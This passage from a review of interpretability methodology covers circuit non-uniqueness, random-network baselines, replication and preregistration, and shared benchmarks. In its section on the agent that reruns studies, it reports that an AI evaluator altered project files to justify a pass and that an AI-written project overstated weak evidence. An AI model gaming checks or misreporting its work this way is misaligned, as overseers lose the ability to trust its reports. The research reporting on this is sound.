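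Larger samples and better scores don't help when a dataset mixes prompts that the model handles in different ways. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately, GPT-2 small's circuits for verb agreement fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

Averaging scores over prompts from two templates can produce a circuit that describes neither group. Suppose edge A scores 0.08 on the first template and 0 on the second, edge B does the reverse, and edge C scores 0.05 on both. With equal numbers of each template, A and B average 0.04, so a cutoff of 0.045 keeps only C. If 60% of the prompts use the first template, A rises to 0.048 and enters the circuit. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make either result more stable, but no more accurate about how the model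 handles each template.

This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, but they didn't paraphrase the verb agreement prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also supports the idea that one task can involve several mechanisms. Each circuit it tested was found on one variant of a task, and fewer than half were faithful on all the other variants.

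### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can also have different edges but do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They built separate datasets from words of different frequencies, from fairly rare to very common, and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models.

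The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and the ones for rare words were larger. But edges found for only one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most frequency ranges alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A researcher who compared only the edges might have missed this overlap in function and concluded that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

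A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. In six models that used different components for the two rules, their tests found a difference in both edges and function. The tests could still have missed separate mechanisms at particular token positions or inside a single component.

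They also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, even those the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by as much as 85 percentage points over tests that kept only the selected connections.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the type of ablation, the measure, the size cutoff and other such choices for one model and one task. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size (0.27 against 0.42 on its instability score), but what they did was almost uncorrelated. Changing the method may therefore select parts that do different jobs, whereas changing the words in a prompt may select different edges from one mechanism.

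### When more data cannot choose

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data of a given kind could not determine its value. A circuit is non-identifiable if other circuits would pass the same tests equally well on every possible prompt. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from the instability they measured, which could come from non-identifiability, sampling noise or both.

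*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by an overlapping team, demonstrated non-identifiability in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team found 85 circuits that reproduced this perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. When they started from candidate algorithms instead and looked for them in the network, they found 159 perfect mappings. XOR has only four possible inputs, so collecting more data can't narrow the list. Larger networks had more valid explanations, and untrained networks had them too.

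*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from an overlapping team, gives an even simpler example. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does one with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest one doesn't help. It does help to run a different kind of test, where the researcher sets the input to 0 and forces one unit to 1.

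| | Correct on normal inputs? | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the model throughout. So non-identifiability depends on both the network and the tests researchers allow, and new interventions can sometimes remove it. The interventions to try are obvious in this example but usually not in a large network.

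Language models can also have more than one circuit for the same behavior. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of edges that could identify the indirect object with everything else set to zero, then searched for a second set while penalizing the reuse of edges from the first. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name on every example. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges in either set, or 4.1%.

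The researchers conclude that each set is one valid mechanism among many and that this redundancy is part of the model's normal operation. The claim about normal operation is doubtful, because accuracy fell to 46% when they removed the first set and kept everything else, even though about 93% of the second set remained. The second set therefore doesn't seem to work as an independent alternative inside the full network. The search may have assembled a subnetwork that can do the task in isolation but that the model doesn't normally use in that form. The result is still strong evidence that perfect accuracy in isolation doesn't identify a unique circuit.

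### A circuit in Mamba-2

Some evidence that circuits are not unique comes from models other than transformers. Mamba models update a compressed internal state as they read text, and a gate controls how strongly each token changes that state. In Mamba-2, each group of channels, called a head, shares one gate. These gates respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) asked whether the heads whose gates respond this way matter most for predicting what comes next.

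Set A contained the heads whose gates responded specifically to the opening marker, and set B contained the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 were in both. The table shows how much removing each set raised the model's loss, in nats, compared with removing random heads. The last two columns leave out the shared heads.

| Model and prediction | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
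|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Removing either full set did more damage than removing random heads, so neither rule found all the important heads. But only the last row still shows extra damage from removing each set when the shared heads are left in place. In the other rows, one set's effect seems to have depended mostly on the 11 to 13 shared heads. "Nearly separate sets with similar effects" is therefore accurate about which heads are in each set but somewhat misleading about which heads cause the damage.

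Removing either set is harmful, unlike removing unit A or unit B in the earlier example. The same harm would occur if both sets were parts of one larger mechanism, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has two interchangeable circuits. It does support the paper's title, since each rule found a set that matters but isn't the only one that does.

The set A heads matter for behavior. In a test of finding a fact in a long text, the 2.7-billion-parameter model succeeded in all 30 trials with these heads and in none without them. But changing the gate signal that Jiang and Zhang used to find the heads moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. They didn't see the same failure in single channels of the older Mamba-1 or in attention heads of Pythia models. They suggest that it arises when many channels share a gate, but Mamba-1 and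 Mamba-2 also differ in other ways.

One proposed check is to choose components by a second rule and then remove the components that appear in only one of the two sets. This takes only two extra ablation runs.

### Dead salmon and random networks

An explanation can also fit a network that has nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because the researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

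*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests removes only the easiest cases. Probes can do much better than chance on a random network because even random layers pass on information about which words are in the text.

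The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomized versions of the network and see how often they do as well:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

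The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, using 100 random versions of the model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but the trained model was not clearly better than the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it was clearly better only in the middle layers. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have located both properties throughout the network.

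This test shows whether training made the information easier to read than it is in a random network. A layer can fail the test and still contain the information, because a word's identity often gives away its part of speech. A different baseline, which keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes only the layers above them, tests what those layers add. In Pythia-160M, the word vectors of place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude, so much of this "world model" exists before the first layer.

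Beating random networks is also an easy test to pass, as the paper acknowledges. In the model with units A and B, a circuit with only A is perfectly faithful and could easily beat a random baseline, but so could a circuit with only B.

### Are several explanations a problem?

Some philosophers reject the assumption that a network must have one correct description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that biologists and neuroscientists study mechanisms at several levels, without treating any one level as the only real one. On this view, descriptions in terms of heads and in terms of directions can both be right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the best explanation depends on what people already understand and what they want to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail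 than someone who has to guarantee its behavior.

This reply is convincing when the descriptions are compatible. The 75 copying circuits are mostly harmless because they seem to pick out different edges of one computation. The reply is less convincing when explanations at the same level propose different algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to help people predict or control a model, but explanations that agree on normal inputs can imply different ways to control it.

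An engineer who believed that the circuit in the two-unit model contained only A would expect disabling A to remove the behavior, but B would still produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that researchers may choose their own questions. But it argues that once they have chosen a question, a set of allowed explanations and a measure of error, there is an objective answer to which explanations fit best. If several fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them, so the engineer would at least know about B.

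## Standards for replicating a localization claim

A second team can check a localization claim in at least four ways. It can rerun the original code, repeat the study on new prompts, repeat it on new models, or test the claim with a different method. A claim can pass some of these checks and fail others, because each settles a different kind of dispute.

### Four kinds of replication

| What the second team does | What a mismatch suggests | Dispute it can settle |
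|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code on the same data | A software problem or an unreported choice | Whether the published numbers follow from the published experiment |
| Uses new prompts | Sampling error, or a result that holds only for some prompts | Whether the finding extends beyond the original prompts |
| Uses new models | A real difference between models, or settings that don't carry over | Whether the location is general |
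| Uses a different method | A flaw in one method, or two methods that answer different questions | Whether the finding depends on one technique |

Rerunning code also reproduces its mistakes. The faulty ablation that Huang found would give the same wrong ranking of heads every time, so someone has to check that the code does what the paper describes. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of speech transcription, includes an "implementation audit" showing that the planned manipulation took place. For an ablation, researchers could confirm that the chosen head now adds nothing to the residual stream and that the other heads in its layer still add what they did before. Shared software makes reruns easier. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that covers the whole process from loading a model to evaluation,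 and demonstrates it by reproducing two established studies.

Repeating an experiment on new prompts from the same source checks for sampling error, and changing the prompts' wording or subjects checks how far the claim extends. For example, early-layer truth probes trained without negated statements would pass only the first test.

When replicating a claim on a new model, it helps to change as little else as possible. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on SAE features and steering, using Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs. It presents its findings as a caution against generalizing from a few good examples. But since both the model and the SAEs differ from Anthropic's, any difference in the results could come from either.

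Agreement between two methods is strong evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the methods may be testing different claims. For example, causal tracing is a poor guide to which layers to edit, but that doesn't refute the claim that the traced layers carry the fact. A team reporting a failed replication first has to show that both methods test the same claim.

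### Sign errors in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) applied one method to five open models and two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts, so differences in method can't explain why the models differ. It studied solutions that go wrong because of a single sign. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave 323 for a determinant whose true value is 83 because it wrote a minus instead of a plus and then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

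The team collected 3,253 solutions, some with a sign error and some correct. They used 1,000 to choose layers and settings (the discovery set) and kept 2,253 for testing (the held-out set). For each solution, they replayed the model's own text up to the sign and measured its lead:

lead = logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

They used the logit lens to compute the lead at every layer, applying the model's final matrix to the residual stream as if that layer were the last. In each model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70–100% of errors.

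For the causal test, they subtracted a "minus" direction at two late layers on errors where the model had written a minus. The table shows results on held-out errors at the highest of three strengths. A flip means the other sign now has the higher logit.

| Model | Errors that peak late (determinants) | Flipped (determinants) | Change in lead | Flipped (integration) | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
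| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | −5.4 | 15 of 28 (54%) | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | −8.1 | 10 of 25 (40%) | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | −4.5 | 13 of 14 (93%) | −20.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | −1.0 | 39 of 56 (70%) | −6.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | −9.0 | 3 of 68 (4%) | −15.1 |

A random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 errors across the discovery and held-out sets, so the effect is specific to the minus direction. The flip rates range from 4% to 93%, but the top figure comes from 14 errors and has a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to almost 100%. Even without that figure, the contrast with Phi is clear, since Phi's errors peaked late most consistently yet were the hardest to flip.

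However, Phi did respond to the intervention. On determinants, its average lead fell by 9.0 logits, more than any other model's. It hardly ever flipped because its median lead started at 17.8 logits, so the wrong sign usually stayed well ahead. Two teams could therefore rank Phi as the most or the least responsive model on this task, depending on whether they measured the change in lead or counted flips. Agarwal and colleagues recognize that Phi's large leads make flips less likely. Even when they adjusted the intervention's strength for each case, only about half the cases flipped.

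"Localized" is also ambiguous here. Phi is the best-localized model if the word means that the lead peaks late. It is poorly localized if the word means that only a few layers write the sign, because about 15 of its 40 layers help write it. With that many layers involved, it is less surprising that an edit to two layers fails.

The late share also depends on which errors are counted. The table includes only errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits, on the grounds that a smaller lead shows no clear decision to locate. Among all of Mistral's held-out determinant errors, 52% peaked in the last quarter, not the 95% shown in the table. The logit lens may also favor late layers, because it reads every layer with a matrix the model learned to use on the last one.

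An intervention can have a high flip rate without correcting mistakes. In Llama, the same edit broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants but none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction represents "minus" whether or not minus is correct.

### What preregistration added

Preregistration means recording predictions and methods before seeing the data that will test them. Agarwal and colleagues wrote six predictions for each model, set pass marks for nearly all of them, and locked the documents in a version-control system before measuring anything on that model's held-out data. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. They had withdrawn the pass mark for the thirtieth prediction before taking any measurements.

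Four of the near misses came from Gemma. The plan specified layers 55 and 58, but the strongest effects in the held-out data were at layers 58 and 60. Without a frozen plan, the team could have switched layers and reported a clean success. The plan also exposes an inconsistency in the paper. According to the main text, layers 58 and 60 were chosen on discovery data, but according to an appendix, they were identified on held-out data. If the appendix is right, Gemma's flip rates in the table aren't a fully independent test.

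Preregistration also made Phi's resistance to steering more convincing. The team had predicted that steering would flip at most 10% of Phi's errors, and it flipped 4%. If the team had explained the failure only afterwards, readers might have suspected a badly chosen direction or strength. But the thresholds were set using discovery data, so the prediction tested whether steering would fail again on new problems, not whether anyone could have predicted the failure from the location alone.

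The pass marks differed between models, so the total of 23 out of 29 isn't the success rate of a single theory. Gemma passed if at least 5% of errors flipped and Phi passed if at most 10% did, so a rate of 8% would have passed for both. One of the 23 passes came from an exploratory test of steering Llama, which the team added after freezing the plan.

Preregistration commits researchers to their definitions but doesn't show that the definitions are good. Researchers would still have to decide whether "localized" should refer to depth or concentration, and whether to measure steering by flips or by changes in the lead.

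Other projects have made their plans harder to change or ignore. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of neural networks that model fluids, software blocked access to sealed test sets for two of the three experiments unless the team had committed the plan and left it unmodified. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also named in advance results that would count against its claims. Seven of these applied, and two of the seven occurred.

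### A shared benchmark

Another way to reduce disagreement is to give every method the same test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark with four main tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It fixes the prompts and the altered version of each prompt that supplies the patched activations, and it keeps some test data private. Methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables are tested on separate tracks.

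The circuit track measures faithfulness with the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the altered one:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

To avoid choosing one cutoff, MIB tests circuits of many sizes and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

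The two scores, CPR and CMD, can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size, and another's have 1.5 because they leave out components that work against the right answer. The second method has the better CPR (1.5 to 0.9), but the first has the better CMD (0.1 to 0.5, where lower is better). CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that help with a task, while CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does on it, including what hurts its performance.

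EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, was the best baseline overall in the version that varies the model's input. Patching each edge exactly didn't always do better, perhaps because it takes so much computation that the team had to use fewer examples. On a small model built to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true edges worse than random scores did (an AUROC of 0.28 against 0.44). Circuits found by patching from altered prompts beat those found with averages, which was expected because the benchmark also evaluates circuits by patching from altered prompts.

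The second track tests whether a set of features carries a particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. It swaps those features between two runs and checks whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide. For the continent variable in Gemma 2, swaps succeeded 75% of the time with DAS, 64% with SAE features and 63% with ordinary neurons, averaged over layers. SAE features generally did no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains its features to succeed on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores.

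No method produced convincing evidence of a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may represent it nonlinearly or not have it at all. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed or that the proposed algorithm was wrong.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams and two methods for the variable track from one team. Combining the scores of several circuit methods worked well, as did discarding edges that helped in some resamples of the data and hurt in others. Discarding these edges also addresses some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured.

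No method was best overall. The filtering approach did especially well on CMD, and the combined one on CPR. A third method, which scores whole paths through the network, tied for the best CMD on indirect objects in GPT-2 (0.02) but did badly in Qwen2.5 (0.57, compared with 0.72 for random scores). It would have seemed far more reliable if it had been tested only on GPT-2.

On the variable track, the new methods raised the score for finding a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 70%. Both used nonlinear functions during training. Arad and colleagues call for more checks that the features come from the model, because Sutter and colleagues had shown that flexible maps can find variables a model doesn't contain.

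Testing methods on a common dataset and measure can show which one scores better under the same conditions. But Mueller and colleagues say that "the metric defines the task", so the test can't show whether those conditions capture what people mean by the behavior.

In the shared task, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on indirect objects in Gemma 2. By the definitions above, one set of circuits can have a CPR of at most 1 plus its CMD, or 1.04 here. The two scores must therefore come from different sets of circuits, even though the method, model and task were the same.

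Even on a shared faithfulness score, the higher-scoring circuit can be worse at reproducing the model's answers. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated methods, the more faithful circuit matched the model's answers less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In another test, they made small and large changes to published circuits. For the greater-than circuit, the more faithful version matched the model's answers less often in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. The study shows that two reasonable measures can conflict, but it doesn't prove which circuit is closer to the model's normal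 mechanism, because the circuits' answers were tested with the rest of the network ablated.

### AI agents that rerun studies

Few reviewers have time to rerun a paper's experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that does this for interpretability research. It reads the report, runs the code, has a separate agent replicate the results, and checks whether the findings extend to new models or data.

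They tested it on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, 10 replicating established work and 10 answering open questions. The other 10 were code repositories written by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check on whether the claims, plan and evidence fit together.

One AI-written project claimed to have found a circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions and presented it as important. But in the project's own validation, ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which is very weak evidence that the behavior is located there. MechEvalAgent identified this contradiction, while the human reviewer said only that the justification was insufficient.

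Another AI-written project reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms, but the rerun gave 0.72. The discrepancy revealed that the original code had used only the first 20 examples, a choice the report didn't mention. The new result was better, so the discrepancy didn't undermine the circuit.

The system found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, and 51 they had missed. Its judgments matched theirs more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run code. People needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system took less than half an hour for most AI-written projects and about an hour for those written by people.

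These failure rates don't describe the published literature, because most of the projects came from AI agents and many failures had mundane causes, such as missing packages. A project also failed a check if any of three runs reported a problem, which raises the failure rates. Only one expert, also an author of the paper, reviewed each project. In early tests, the evaluator sometimes altered a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

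Automated reruns are good at finding broken code, missing files and numbers that don't match, but less good at judging whether a new model is a fair test of a claim. For example, the experts objected when the system counted a vague similarity between early layers as generalization.

### A protocol for localization claims

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim should specify the quantity it is about, the interventions it covers, and the alternative explanations that the evidence can't rule out. Together with safeguards from other studies, these requirements form a practical protocol, which the table applies to a hypothetical claim about refusal.

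| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Sense of "where" | Causal: changing the activations changes whether the model refuses |
| Unit and budget (how large the location may be) | One direction in the residual stream, at one layer and one token position |
| Prompts | English requests from two named datasets, with harmless requests worded like the harmful ones |
| Measure | Share of responses that refuse, plus a logit difference |
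| Held-out data | Choose the layer and direction on one set of prompts, then test them once on another |
| Matched controls | Random directions of the same length, and equally well-optimized directions in other layers |
| Interventions | Add the direction on harmless requests and remove it on harmful ones |
| Models | Several families, with the layer chosen by the same rule in each |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, and how often resampled prompts select the same layer |

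The matched controls follow the examples of Huang and of Wang and Veitch. For circuits, the resampling test could use the overlap threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest, though it would be premature to set one threshold for the whole field.

Under this protocol, the claim "Refusal is in layer 13" might become "In three of four models, adding this direction at the selected layer raised refusals of harmless English requests from 2% to 85%, while random directions never raised them above 4%." (The numbers are invented.) Another team could test the longer version, and it leaves open whether other directions would also work.

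It would also help to report which results would count against the claim. If the team decides in advance that equal success in a random layer would be one of them, it can't later present that result as evidence of redundancy.

### Cost and premature standards

Full replication takes a lot of work. Gemma makes so few sign errors that Agarwal and colleagues had to give it 4,050 determinants to find enough of them, and their Llama integration test still had only 14 held-out cases. Preregistration also takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, reports that researchers who use it describe more stress and longer projects but generally recommend it. At the time, AI conferences and journals didn't require preregistration.

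*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments cost little, since researchers can try many variations and report the one that works. It is responding to critics who call preregistration pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can rerun it. The paper's argument applies well to localization, where a sweep over layers, positions and measures can produce hundreds of results in an afternoon. The paper adds that researchers can still explore, as long as they label the work as exploration. A sensible compromise would be to explore freely and save the full protocol for claims that others will build on, such as a claim about which layer a deception monitor should read.

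The worry about premature standards is harder to answer. MIB treats a component as equivalent to all its outgoing connections, which puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage. If everyone optimized for its scores, the field could settle on one definition of a circuit before knowing whether it is the right one. Mueller and colleagues included less-studied tasks in MIB to discourage narrow optimization and plan to keep updating it. Standardizing what papers report is less risky than standardizing which measure they use, because readers can then see when two studies measured different things.

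### Is usefulness enough?

The most fundamental objection is that location may not matter. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to a real goal, then judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, if a probe catches deception, it matters little whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

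Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test and fail at the real goal. They point to edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They therefore want researchers to state claims in causal terms, using three levels of evidence that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusal, these are:

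- Association: activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses. This doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal.
- Intervention: changing these activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that they are the only mechanism.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, a specific change would have made the model refuse. This doesn't show what would happen on other prompts.

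Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could imply a higher level of evidence than the method provided. Typically, researchers described a probing result by saying that a layer "encodes" a concept. The figure is rough because AI models labeled the claims, and the share fell from 53.5% to 41.9% when the main model repeated the task with a fixed prompt. The labeling rules also assigned "encodes" to the highest level, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read something. They say that the study measures wording and isn't evidence that the findings are unreliable.

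The third level is also easier to reach in neural networks than in most sciences. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. It is still difficult to decide what to hold fixed and to show that no other component could do the same job.

The pragmatic view is compatible with causal terms, because how much a user needs to know depends on the use. A company can measure a monitor's error rate by testing it on the kind of conversations it will monitor in practice, without knowing whether the model uses the signal. A team removing dangerous knowledge has to consider questions nobody has asked yet and attempts to retrain the model. A good score on the original prompts isn't enough for that team because, as Guo and colleagues found, the knowledge may still be recoverable.
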